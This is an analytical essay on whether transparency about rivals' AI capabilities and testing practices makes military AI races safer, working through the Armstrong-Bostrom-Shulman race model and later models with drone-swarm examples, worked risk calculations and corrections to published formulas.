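# Transparency about rivals' capabilities and testing practices in military AI races

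## What rival militaries can know about each other's AI

Many armed forces are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their weapons, intelligence work and command systems. States competing to field such systems have to judge, usually with little evidence, how capable their rivals' systems are and how carefully their rivals test them before use. A state that misjudges may rush a weapon into service before it works properly, or may fall behind without noticing.

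Whether better information makes the competition safer may depend on what a state learns about its rival. A government that learns its rival is years behind has little reason to hurry. If it learns that the rival is equally advanced, it may skip tests to get ahead, but it may feel less pressure to do so if it also learns that the rival tests its weapons thoroughly.

The race for the atomic bomb illustrates the risks of not knowing how close a rival is to a new weapon. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of the Second World War, feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay while the scientists made more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and others worried until the first test explosion. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology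 Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the preference for speed partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

### Four things a state might learn

Suppose two hostile neighbours, A and B, are each developing a swarm of autonomous drones. Once launched, the drones search an area for armoured vehicles and attack them without an operator approving each target. Each army wants to field its swarm first.

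Before A's commanders can rely on the swarm, engineers have to test it and count how often it goes wrong. They have to fly it in wind and heat, over forest and desert, with the radio links jammed and with civilian trucks among the tanks. This is test and evaluation, the trials and analysis a military uses to find out whether a system works and how it fails. It is one of several assurance practices, which are all the steps that justify trust in a system. Others include review, approval to field, monitoring in service and incident reporting.

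B's intelligence service would probably first want to know A's capability, which here means how well A can build or use the swarm before any gain from cutting safety. This includes how many drones A's factories can make in a month, how many can fly together, and what share of the tanks they find. Governments deliberately make much of this information public. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported a plan to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a competition. *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026) includes a photograph of an uncrewed combat jet firing a missile over the Mojave Desert. B can use such information to help estimate how far ahead or behind it is, but can learn almost nothing from it about how often the jet or the swarm fails.

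B might instead learn about A's assurance practices, for example that A flies every new version of the swarm's software for 500 hours in five climates, and that an office outside the programme can refuse to let it into service. B could then estimate how long A will take, and how likely A's drones are to attack something they should not, without learning how to beat them. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the option of publishing how a military tests its AI while withholding the technical details. Similarly, the US military urges other states to conduct strict legal reviews of new weapons, but does not share its own reviews of particular ones.

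Test results and known faults are far more sensitive. If A's engineers trained the swarm on pictures of forests, it might misidentify vehicles in the desert. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives this as an example of a failure that can go undetected until real use. If A's testers find the fault and B hears of it, B's generals can try to move the fighting to the desert.

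Rivals learn about faults in each other's drones and AI systems through the press as well as through spies. In July 2026 the US Army held an exercise in the Mojave to test drones and AI-enabled command systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, published in August, reported that it involved nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allies, and more than 90 technologies. On 11 October, 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, said that servers had overheated, strong sun had forced a drone to land, and drones had lost their signal behind mountain peaks. The same day, Коммерсантъ's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026) reported failures caused by heat and wind to Russian readers.

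The Chinese article also mentioned an instruction from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to stop pursuing technical perfection and buy products that are good enough and ready to use. The instruction is an ambiguous clue to American assurance practices. A rival could read it as a sign that the Americans will test less, or merely that they prefer products that already exist.

Accidents are the remaining source of information. If part of A's swarm crosses the border and hits a customs post, B learns that either something went wrong or somebody in A wanted it to look like an accident. CNAS points out that a state may be unable to tell whether an autonomous system did what its commanders intended. B also can't conclude from one accident that A tests badly. In 2025, Reuters reported that US Navy drone boats had stalled and collided in a test after a software glitch. A foreign navy could treat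 the story as evidence of poor software, or as evidence that the Americans find faults before a war. A state that tests thoroughly will also find more faults, so a long list of them may be a sign of care. B needs to know something about A's assurance practices before it can interpret A's failures.

### Safety levels and the race to the bottom

Formal models of these races represent a racer's precautions as a single safety level, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), whose race model later work extends, *s* is also the probability that the winner's system succeeds without a disaster. If A wins with a swarm at *s* = 0.6, there is a 40 per cent chance of a disaster, which would harm both A and B. Precautions slow a racer down, so a lower *s* improves its chance of finishing first.

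In a scenario CNAS describes, officers who believe that other countries are hurrying feel pressed to shorten their own tests, and militaries field poorly tested systems for fear that a rival will deploy first. This race to the bottom leaves both sides running more risk than either wants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem among AI companies, which all end up investing less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions stay much the same.

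There is some doubt that attention to safety makes a military lose its lead in a race. CNAS itself argues that rigorous testing takes longer but produces weapons that work better, and that military bureaucracies have strong reasons to want reliable equipment. Its historical examples of haste come from wartime, when delay leads to deaths. Competitive pressure may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven technologies into jet engines and ballistic missiles that matured only after the war.

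A small calculation shows how the trap works. States A and B are equally capable, and each chooses between full testing (*s* = 1) and a shortened programme (*s* = 0.6). If they choose alike, each has an even chance of winning. If only one shortens its testing, it wins for certain. A state's own safe victory scores 1, and a disaster scores 0. A rival's safe victory scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity: how bad that victory is for the loser, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). A's expected scores are as follows.

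| Choices | A's score if *e* = 1 | A's score if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A cuts, B tests fully | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A tests fully, B cuts | 0 | 0.30 |
| Both cut | 0.30 | 0.45 |

When *e* = 1, A and B each do better by cutting testing, whatever the other does. So both cut it and each scores 0.30, although each would have scored 0.50 if both had tested fully. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real racers might reach it in small steps, each reducing its safety a little in response to the other's last reduction.

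When *e* = 0.5 there are two equilibria, and A's best reply is to do whatever it expects B to do. If A expects B to test fully, it does better by testing fully too (0.75 against 0.60), and if it expects B to cut testing, it does better by cutting (0.45 against 0.30). Full testing is harder to sustain in the formal models than in this two-way choice, because a racer in them can reduce safety by any amount, and a very small reduction may be enough to get ahead of an equal rival.

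### What racers know in the models

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, and Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same three to write specifically about states racing for a military technology. In all three, the racers know the range from which capabilities are drawn, so even an uninformed racer can reason about averages.

With no information, no racer knows any capability, including its own. A racer may know its budget and how many engineers it has, but have little idea how hard it is to build a working drone swarm. With private information, each racer knows only its own capability. It has results from its own test range but has to guess at its rival's. With public information, every racer knows every capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the no-information case as a lower bound, since real states usually have some understanding of how to build the technology they want. They also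 doubt that rivals' capabilities are often common knowledge, citing the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme.

The three cases differ only in what the racers know about capability. A racer never observes a rival's tests, but infers the rival's safety level by working out what the rival would choose in equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels only in a footnote, as one way to refine the model.

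### Why software is hard to observe

States have often been able to count one another's large weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, had no provision for verification. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) suggests that this may have been because governments assumed they could see capital ships being built. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verify their missile treaties of the 1970s by their own means, including satellite images. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, contrasts the cascades of centrifuges needed to enrich uranium for a bomb, which are large and obvious, with autonomy, which exists mainly in software.

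Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside, and that inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. They argue that AI has no comparable measurement. Researchers who study the internal parts of neural networks to work out what the networks do have not yet produced evidence that experts would universally accept.

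A military can photograph a rival's drones, measure their wings and count the launch trucks. Altmann (2024) observes in *Verification Is Possible* that bomb bays and weapon mounts are also visible. But the same armed drone can attack either autonomously or under a human operator's remote control, and only the control software differs. The military may be able to see the cameras a drone uses to navigate without learning anything about the navigation algorithm.

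Even if B could inspect the software in A's swarm and had accurate test records, an update could make that information out of date within a month. Altmann notes that A could load a modified version soon after inspectors had approved the old one, and CNAS adds that a state can update software across many weapons far more easily than it can build more missiles. A state may also have ordinary military reasons to update its weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium exercise in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognised them as targets. The remedy was a software update, and participants had to consider how the duty of legal review applied to the changed weapon.

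A military can more easily find out what AI weapons its rival has than how reliable they are. A parade can show that the rival owns drones, and a satellite image can show how many are on an airfield. A live demonstration adds only how the drones behave under conditions the rival chose, and CNAS warned in 2021 that AI systems can perform very well in the laboratory and then fail dramatically when their surroundings change. To estimate how often a drone swarm fails, the military would need to observe many trials in many conditions, or see the rival's own records of them.

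B has some ways of finding out more. If A's drones patrol near the border, B can watch how they behave for months without seeing their code. CNAS also allows that AI tools for collecting and analysing information could make military power much easier to judge, even though the move to software makes it harder.

### Two claims about transparency

In formal models of AI races, racers who know more about one another's capabilities may take more risk, because those who discover that they are closely matched will cut back on safety to win.

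The other claim concerns assurance practices. It is that a state able to see how its rivals test could keep its own safety margins, while secrecy pushes it into a worst-case assumption, planning as if the rival were as dangerous as the evidence allows. Supporters of this claim favour confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notification or exchange of information, that reduce misjudgment between rivals without limiting weapons. The two claims are compatible, since A may know a great deal about how well B's swarm fights and nothing about how B tests it, or the reverse.

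## Why knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk

The claim about capabilities goes back to a paper that Armstrong and colleagues issued as a technical report in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. They model teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but offer the model for any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage. They write in the abstract that the danger grows the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, and about their own, though their mathematics supports this only in part. Later writers have repeated the claim. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, for example, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) credit the paper with showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

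### How the race works

Each racer has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the racer with the highest score wins. As before, the winner's *s* is also the chance that its system avoids a disaster. Suppose A's drone programme has a capability of 1.5 and A chooses *s* = 0.8, while B's has a capability of 1.2 and B chooses *s* = 0.4. A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.8, so the weaker programme wins, and there is a 60 per cent chance that its swarm causes a disaster.

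The payoffs are the same as in the earlier calculation, with a rival's safe victory worth 1 − *e*. Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmity above 1, at which racers would prefer a disaster to the other side's victory.

In the model, each racer's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A racer that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score, so µ determines how much differences in capability matter compared with differences in care. If µ is 0.2, a racer can overtake any rival that tests fully by giving up at most a fifth of its safety. If µ is 5, the capability gap exceeds one point in most races, so the weaker side cannot catch a rival that tests fully even by abandoning all testing.

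### When no racer knows any capability

If neither racer knows its own capability or its rival's, both are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same *s* and each has an even chance of winning. To find that *s*, suppose A cuts its safety by a very small amount, ε.

The chance that the two capabilities are close enough for this cut to change the result is ε/µ. When it does, A exchanges a rival's victory, worth *s*(1 − *e*), for its own, worth *s*, and so gains *se*. The expected benefit is ε*se*/µ. Against this, A would have won half the time anyway, and those victories are now less safe by ε, which costs it ε/2. The benefit and the cost are equal when

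*s* = µ/2*e*,

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives *s* = 0.5. If both racers were at *s* = 0.8, A would gain 0.008 and lose 0.005 by cutting its *s* by 0.01, so it would cut. At *s* = 0.5, the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so A has no reason to cut further.

### When each racer knows only its own capability

A racer that knows its own capability, *x*, can adjust its level of safety accordingly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and notes that its solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each racer responds as well as it can to a rival whose capability it has to guess.

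In this equilibrium the more capable racer always wins, so A's chance of winning is the chance that B's capability is below *x*, which is *x*/µ. Safety rises in proportion to capability, so that *s* = *kx* for some number *k*. If A cuts its safety by ε, it can beat rivals slightly more capable than itself. Those rivals spend part of their extra capability on safety, and their scores rise by only 1 − *k* for each unit of capability. The cut therefore takes A past all rivals up to ε/(1 − *k*) above it. Its expected benefit is *se* × ε/((1 − *k*)µ), and its expected cost is ε*x*/µ. Setting these equal and putting *kx* in place of *s* gives *ke* = 1 − *k*, so *k* = 1/(1 + *e*) and

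*s* = *x*/(1 + *e*),

again with a ceiling of 1.

With *e* = 1, a racer with capability 1.8 chooses *s* = 0.9, and one with capability 0.2 chooses *s* = 0.1. The weak racer is reckless because its carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and it will probably lose.

### When both racers know both capabilities

Here only the gap between the two capabilities matters. Say that A is ahead and chooses *s*. To win, B has to go below A's safety level by slightly more than the gap, so it would win at a safety level of about *s* − gap. Since a safe victory is worth 1, that is also what B can expect to score. If B lets A win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). B holds back as long as *s* − gap is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ gap/*e*. A wants to be as careful as it can without losing, so it chooses

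*s* = gap/*e*,

or full safety if the gap is at least *e*.

For example, suppose the gap is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. If A chose *s* = 0.6, B could win at just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get if A won. So A has to go lower. At *s* = 0.4, B would get 0.2 whether it won or A did, and A is secure. If the gap is zero, neither side is secure until both have given up all precautions.

B's safety level in this equilibrium is lower than A's. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who build the same race into a more general model, give B's level as (1 − *e*) times the leader's when the gap is smaller than *e*. In the example, A is at 0.4 and B is at 0.2. B's lower level doesn't add to the risk of disaster in the 2013 model, because B loses and only the winner can cause a disaster.

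### The overall risk

The race's overall risk is the winner's 1 − *s*, averaged over all the capabilities the racers might have. With no information, it is 1 − µ/2*e*, or zero once µ reaches 2*e*.

With private information, the winner's capability is the higher of two random draws, which averages 2µ/3. The winner's average safety level is therefore 2µ/(3(1 + *e*)) if µ is no more than 1 + *e*. With public information, the average gap between the two draws is µ/3, so the average safety level is µ/(3*e*) if µ is no more than *e*. When µ is larger than *e*, the leader tests fully in some races, and the risk is *e*/µ − *e*²/(3µ²).

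| µ | *e* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 56% | 42% |

The no-information case is the safest in every row and throughout the model. Moving from private to public information leaves the risk unchanged in the top row, raises it in the middle row and lowers it in the bottom row. The sentence in the abstract is therefore too strong even for the model it describes. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that public information can be safer than private when µ and *e* are both low.

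Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk in some races and lowers it in others. Suppose µ = 2 and *e* = 1, with A's capability at 1.8 and B's at 1.7. With private information, A knows that it is strong and that B is probably weaker, so it chooses *s* = 0.9 and the risk is 10 per cent. If both sides learn each other's capabilities, A has to drop to *s* = 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 per cent. But if B's capability is only 0.6, A learns that it is 1.2 ahead and tests fully, and the risk falls from 10 per cent to zero. The risk also falls slightly, from 80 per cent to 70, when both are weak, at 0.4 and 0.1.

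With public information, the dangerous races are the close ones, while with private information they are the ones between two weak racers. Both become rarer as µ grows, but the chance of two low draws falls in proportion to 1/µ², while the chance of two draws landing close together falls only in proportion to 1/µ. At µ = 5 and *e* = 1, the risk is about 5 per cent with private information and 19 per cent with public information. Openness therefore causes the largest relative increase in risk in races where the overall risk is already fairly low.

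Lower enmity favours public information, which explains the bottom row. When *e* is 0.5, a leader tests fully once it is 0.5 ahead, because losing is no longer bad enough for the laggard to take the risk of overtaking. With µ = 1, a lead that large occurs in a quarter of all races. With private information, even the strongest possible racer, at *x* = 1, chooses only *s* = 0.67 because a rival may be just behind it, so every race in that row's private case carries a risk of at least 33 per cent.

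At *e* = 0.5, public information is safer when µ is below about 1.67, and private information is safer above that. For *e* below about 0.6, the switch occurs at µ = ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*). Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with (1 + *e*) cubed, but the 2013 formulas give (1 + *e*) squared.

Military races often have more than two entrants, and this usually raises the risk. With *n* racers and no information, *s* is µ/*en*. At µ = 2 and *e* = 1, going from two racers to five therefore raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent. With five racers in the other two cases, the risk is 67 per cent. With private information and a high µ, however, adding racers can lower the risk. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, it is 3 per cent with two racers and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak racers take large risks and a weak racer is less likely to beat four others than one.

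### Knowledge as a hazard

Armstrong and colleagues call the result a special case of an information hazard. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of Armstrong's two co-authors, who defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause harm.

Most of Bostrom's military examples concern an enemy who becomes stronger, for instance because spies obtain the blueprints of a new weapon or a successful bomb test shows other countries that a bomb is possible. In the race model, A and B learn only where they stand relative to each other, and each becomes more reckless when they turn out to be close. At µ = 2 and *e* = 1, both would do better on average if they had not found out.

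Real intelligence work mixes these two effects. A spy who reports how good A's swarm is may also report how it works, and then the gap shrinks. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. In the 2013 model, a racer's knowledge never changes anyone's capability.

The hazard also depends on both sides knowing each other's capability, and on each knowing that the other knows. Suppose that µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and that A's spies learn B's capability without B finding out. B still sets its safety level at half its capability, and A chooses the highest safety level that will still beat B. Averaged over all capabilities, the risk of disaster is then 62.5 per cent, slightly lower than the 67 per cent in both the private and public cases. A's expected score rises from 0.17 to 0.29, and most of that gain comes from B's loss. So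 a government has good reason to spy on its rival even in a race where both would be better off if neither knew the other's capability. If both succeed and each finds out that the other has, they end up in the public case.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Space Race as an example of the public case. Before October 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower chose not to hurry. After the Soviets launched Sputnik, he gave priority to the delayed Vanguard project. An American satellite launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January 1958. They contrast this with South Africa, which put secrecy ahead of speed when it built nuclear weapons. It had six by 1990, and no rival had started a race in response.

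Neither example is strong evidence. Sputnik showed the Americans how far the Soviets had got, but it also showed the world how much prestige a satellite could bring, and either could have made Eisenhower hurry. South Africa's neighbours might have been unable to build a bomb even if they had known about its programme.

Based on their result, Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggest encouraging racers to share more where µ and *e* are low, and to keep their private knowledge secret where either is higher. In a footnote, they add that such secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and so harder to reach an agreement if the racers need one. Elsewhere they recommend trust, shared discoveries and joint projects as ways to reduce enmity.

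The footnote matters because enmity has a large effect on the risk. At µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk is 42 per cent with public information and 33 per cent with secrecy. If openness reduced *e* to 0.5, the risk with public information would be 23 per cent. At this µ, openness is safer than secrecy if it lowers enmity from 1 to below about 0.76. The model leaves open whether showing a rival one's weapons makes it less hostile, and a display of strength could have the opposite effect.

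### How well the premises fit military AI

In the abstract of the journal version, Armstrong and colleagues say that the practical lessons apply if the results persist in more realistic models. Several of their assumptions fit an atomic bomb project better than an army that buys drones.

They defend the idea that a racer might not know its own capability by pointing to the AI research of 2013, when organisations did not know how hard AI would be to build. An army that already flies a swarm over a test range knows much more about its own capability, though it may still be wrong about how the swarm would perform in a war. It therefore cannot achieve the zeros in the no-information column, and no defence ministry would stop measuring its own weapons to achieve them. The useful comparison for governments is between private and public information, and which is riskier depends on µ and *e*.

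In an Effective Altruism Forum post, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call two other assumptions unrealistic. One is that the racer with the higher score is certain to win. Luck plays a part in most research, and according to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads decide the race.

The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. For drone swarms this is false. If A fields its swarm in March and B fields one in June, either may attack a customs post by mistake, and B's may be more likely to, since B was behind and cut its tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's safety level count as well, with a weight of up to one half. Each side then suffers only part of the harm from its own carelessness, as a country does with pollution that drifts across its border,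 so it takes less care. If the two sides count equally and *e* = 1, the safety level with no information is half what it was, or µ/4. At µ = 2 the risk in that case rises from zero to 50 per cent. Weak racers have a reason to be more careful, because their safety now matters even when they lose, but in the simulations this was not enough to compensate. The more the loser's safety counted, the higher the risk was in all three information cases.

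Military AI races also have no single finish line. Armies field the technology in increments, perhaps a better target recogniser this year and a new way of sharing data between drones the next. B can lose the race for one version and win the next. Roussel and colleagues make a similar point about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. They say a country that has lost the race may still build its own system, with its own chance of a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) lists repeated public signals and uncertain capabilities among the features of real races that simple designs omit.

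When militaries field new capabilities in increments, enmity (*e*) is probably low for any one increment. Emery-Xu and colleagues make this point about the next fighter jet or tank. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut much safety for a single upgrade, because losing leaves them only slightly worse off than winning. In the 2013 model, public information compares best with private information when enmity is low, so the information hazard may be weak for routine upgrades. It would be stronger for a system that either side expected to decide a war, or in a crisis, when being a few months behind might matter a great deal. Each upgrade is also another chance for an accident, so even small risks add up over many upgrades.

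Roussel and colleagues object that earlier work made a disaster at most as bad as subordination to the winner. In their own model, two states decide whether to race for superintelligence or pause, and the harm from a disaster, *C*, can be larger than the whole value of winning. This needs no new formula, because rescaling the payoffs so that a disaster scores 0 and a safe victory scores 1 gives back the 2013 race, with an enmity of *e*/(1 + *C*). States that greatly fear a disaster therefore behave as if they did not much mind losing to each other. For example, if *e* = 1 and *C* = 1, the race is the one in the bottom row of the table.

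Roussel and colleagues nevertheless conjecture, citing the 2013 paper, that a pause would be easier to sustain if the racers were less certain how far ahead or behind they were. They did not model this. Their states also have only two options, whereas racers in the 2013 model can choose any safety level, so the 2013 results may not carry over. But a high *C* means a low effective enmity, which in the 2013 formulas favours public information across a wider range of µ. This is some reason to doubt the conjecture.

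Many military accidents harm only one side. A swarm that misidentifies a lorry kills the people in it, who may all belong to the same side. If the victims are mostly B's, A has less reason to be careful than in any version of this model. A mistake that started a war between A and B would be much closer to the shared disaster in the formulas.

### Racers who can watch and respond

The conclusion depends most on the assumption that each racer chooses its safety level once and never sees the other's choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that questions about what racers can observe, and how they might coordinate over time, do not arise in such a race. A real army can start out carefully, see that its rival has sped up, and speed up too. If the rival expects this response, it may not speed up in the first place.

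Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, built a model in which this can happen. The model has two firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If each can see the other's capability, both may keep to the safe speed *g*, because a firm that went faster would set off a race.

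Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a delay of *L*. A firm can race for that whole time before its rival notices, gaining a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If safety research advances at half the maximum speed and the delay is a year, the lead is worth six months of work at full speed. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race regardless of the delay. When it is in a middle range, they can keep holding back only if the delay is short enough. When it is high enough, they can hold back regardless of the delay.

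In this model, hidden capabilities make the race more dangerous, which is the opposite of the 2013 result for bitter rivals. In the 2013 model, A's capability is fixed, and B can use knowledge of it only to decide whether to gamble. Here, A's capability shows how fast A has been going, and B can respond to that. The assumption of secrecy fits weapons programmes well, since armies commonly conceal a system until they field it. But the model has no equivalent of skipping tests, because safety research goes on at the same speed whatever the firms do, and they can be careful only by slowing down.

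Faster information does not always help, even when racers can respond to it. *Racing to Ruin* models firms that can only continue or stop permanently, each suspecting that its rival may be a type that never stops. A firm that will learn quickly when its rival has stopped has less to lose by waiting for the rival to stop first. So when the firms trust each other moderately, faster monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once. The equilibrium returns when monitoring becomes faster still.

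The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), is closer to how states field weapons. In each period a state decides whether to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon, or wait until it understands it better. It can also choose between a more powerful version and a safer one. They find that a close race is not always the most dangerous. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles, and the risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not gamble and the risk is higher in a close race. If they are right, news that two hostile armies are level could be reassuring, whereas in the 2013 model it would mean the greatest danger.

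In all three of the 2013 paper's cases, a racer has to deduce how carefully its rival tests, so the result is not an argument for hiding test procedures. If A announced that it flies each new version for 500 hours in five climates, that would not change *c* for either side or any of the information B can have in the model. But if A also reported that the swarm found nine out of ten tanks on those flights, B would learn something about A's capability.

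## When public knowledge makes the race safer

In the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* (online November 2023, in print 2024), Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states in which luck partly determines the winner. They conclude that openness about capabilities is safer than keeping them private, unless small leads nearly always decide the race.

The paper's account of how disclosure affects close and lopsided races is sound. Its conclusion about luck is doubtful because its formula for private information is not a solution to the race it models.

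### Adding luck

Each state's score is still its capability minus its safety level, but a higher score now only improves the odds. If A's score is ahead of B's by *d*, A wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where exp(*z*) means 2.718 raised to the power *z*, and *m* is decisiveness, or how surely a small lead in performance wins the race.

Suppose A and B are equally capable, and A cuts its safety level from 0.8 to 0.7, which puts it ahead by 0.1. If *m* is 1, A's chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to only 52. It rises to 65 per cent if *m* is 6, 88 per cent if *m* is 20 and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the 2013 race.

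Emery-Xu and colleagues link *m* to how well researchers understand the work ahead of them. When engineers must try many ideas to find one that works, the weaker team may find it first, and *m* is low. When the technology is a new version of an existing one, engineers know what to do, and *m* is high. A low *m* differs from the no-information case because a state may know exactly how good its engineers are and still not know which team will find a working idea first.

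Luck weakens the temptation to cut tests. Take two states that know they are equal, both at safety level *s*. If A cuts its safety by a very small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Each time this turns a loss into a win, A gains *se*, so the expected benefit is *m*ε*se*/4. The cost is ε/2, because A would have won half the time anyway and those victories are now less safe. The two are equal when

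*s* = 2/(*me*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. In the 2013 race, equal states gave up all their precautions. With *e* = 0.9, they now keep a safety level of 0.11 if *m* is 20 and 0.37 if *m* is 6, and they test fully once *m* falls to about 2.2.

### Close races and lopsided ones

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two opposite effects of disclosure, both of which occur even when luck plays no part in the race. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety sharply.

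The table gives the risk of disaster with public information when *e* is 0.9 and each state makes its best reply to the other.

| Gap in capability | *m* unlimited | *m* = 6 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 63% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 58% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 46% | 17% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 9% |

Luck makes close races much safer but adds some danger to the most lopsided ones. With a gap of 1 and *m* = 6, the leader tests fully. The laggard chooses a safety level of only about 0.3 and still has a 15 per cent chance of winning. Without luck, it would have no chance of winning, so its carelessness would not matter.

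According to Stafford and colleagues, a laggard like this gambles on deploying an inferior system early when the system's chance of success and enmity are both high, because the potential gain depends on the product of the two. Once it catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance more safely. They compare the laggard to a runner who is close enough to keep racing but can win only by cutting a corner.

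News of a wide gap is therefore most reassuring when the laggard is weak or not very hostile. Stafford and colleagues add that a world with few secrets could also help weak laggards become capable, which might raise the risk considerably.

### Where the risks cross

A government deciding whether to favour openness does not know in advance which gap it will reveal, so any comparison of public with private information has to average over all possible gaps. Emery-Xu and colleagues did this by simulation for µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer when *m* is below that. They also report that having no information is never riskier than having private information. Their formula for the no-information case gives a risk of about 5 per cent at *m* = 6 and zero when *m* is below about 4.8.

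At *e* = 0.9, the simulated µ is almost exactly the value at which the 2013 formulas give private and public information the same risk, 49.5 per cent, and a chart in Emery-Xu and colleagues' draft of August 2023 marks the point. The difference between the two cases therefore disappears again as *m* grows without limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues print a mistaken cube in their condition for public information to be riskier at unlimited *m*. Even when corrected, the condition does not cover this race, because it holds only when µ is at least 1 + *e*.

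They explain the crossing by how much a little extra performance improves the odds of winning. Near a tie, each extra unit of performance adds *m*/4 to the chance of winning, so as *m* falls, states that know they are close soon lose their reason to cut tests. With private information, they argue, the winner and the loser are usually some way apart, so a little extra performance hardly changes the odds. A fall in *m* then reduces the temptation to cut tests by less, and states raise their safety more slowly.

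This argument is based only on the average gap. A state that does not know its rival's capability has to allow for every possible rival, including those just ahead of it, which it could beat by cutting safety slightly. In the simulation, states with private information take large risks at high *m*, whereas they would test fully if extra performance really made almost no difference there.

The formula for private information has a related fault. When µ is close to zero, both states have nearly the same capability and know it, so the three information cases are the same race and should give the same safety level. For *e* = 1 and *m* = 4, the tie formula above and Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for no information both give 0.5, but their formula for private information gives 0.35. That formula would be correct for a different race, in which each state sees its luck as part of its capability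 before choosing a safety level, and the higher score then wins for certain.

The next table compares the risk given by their formula with the risk found by solving the described race numerically, again for µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9.

| *m* | No information | Private, their formula | Private, solved directly | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| 6 | 5% | 43% | 35% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

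Their formula reproduces the crossing near *m* = 6, but in the direct solution public information is riskier at both *m* = 3 and *m* = 6. The no-information case is still the safest.

Luck helps more under private information mainly because it makes weak states more careful. Without luck, a state with a capability of 0.12 chooses a safety level of 0.06. With luck at *m* = 6, the same state is more likely to win and face the risks of its own system, so it chooses about 0.29.

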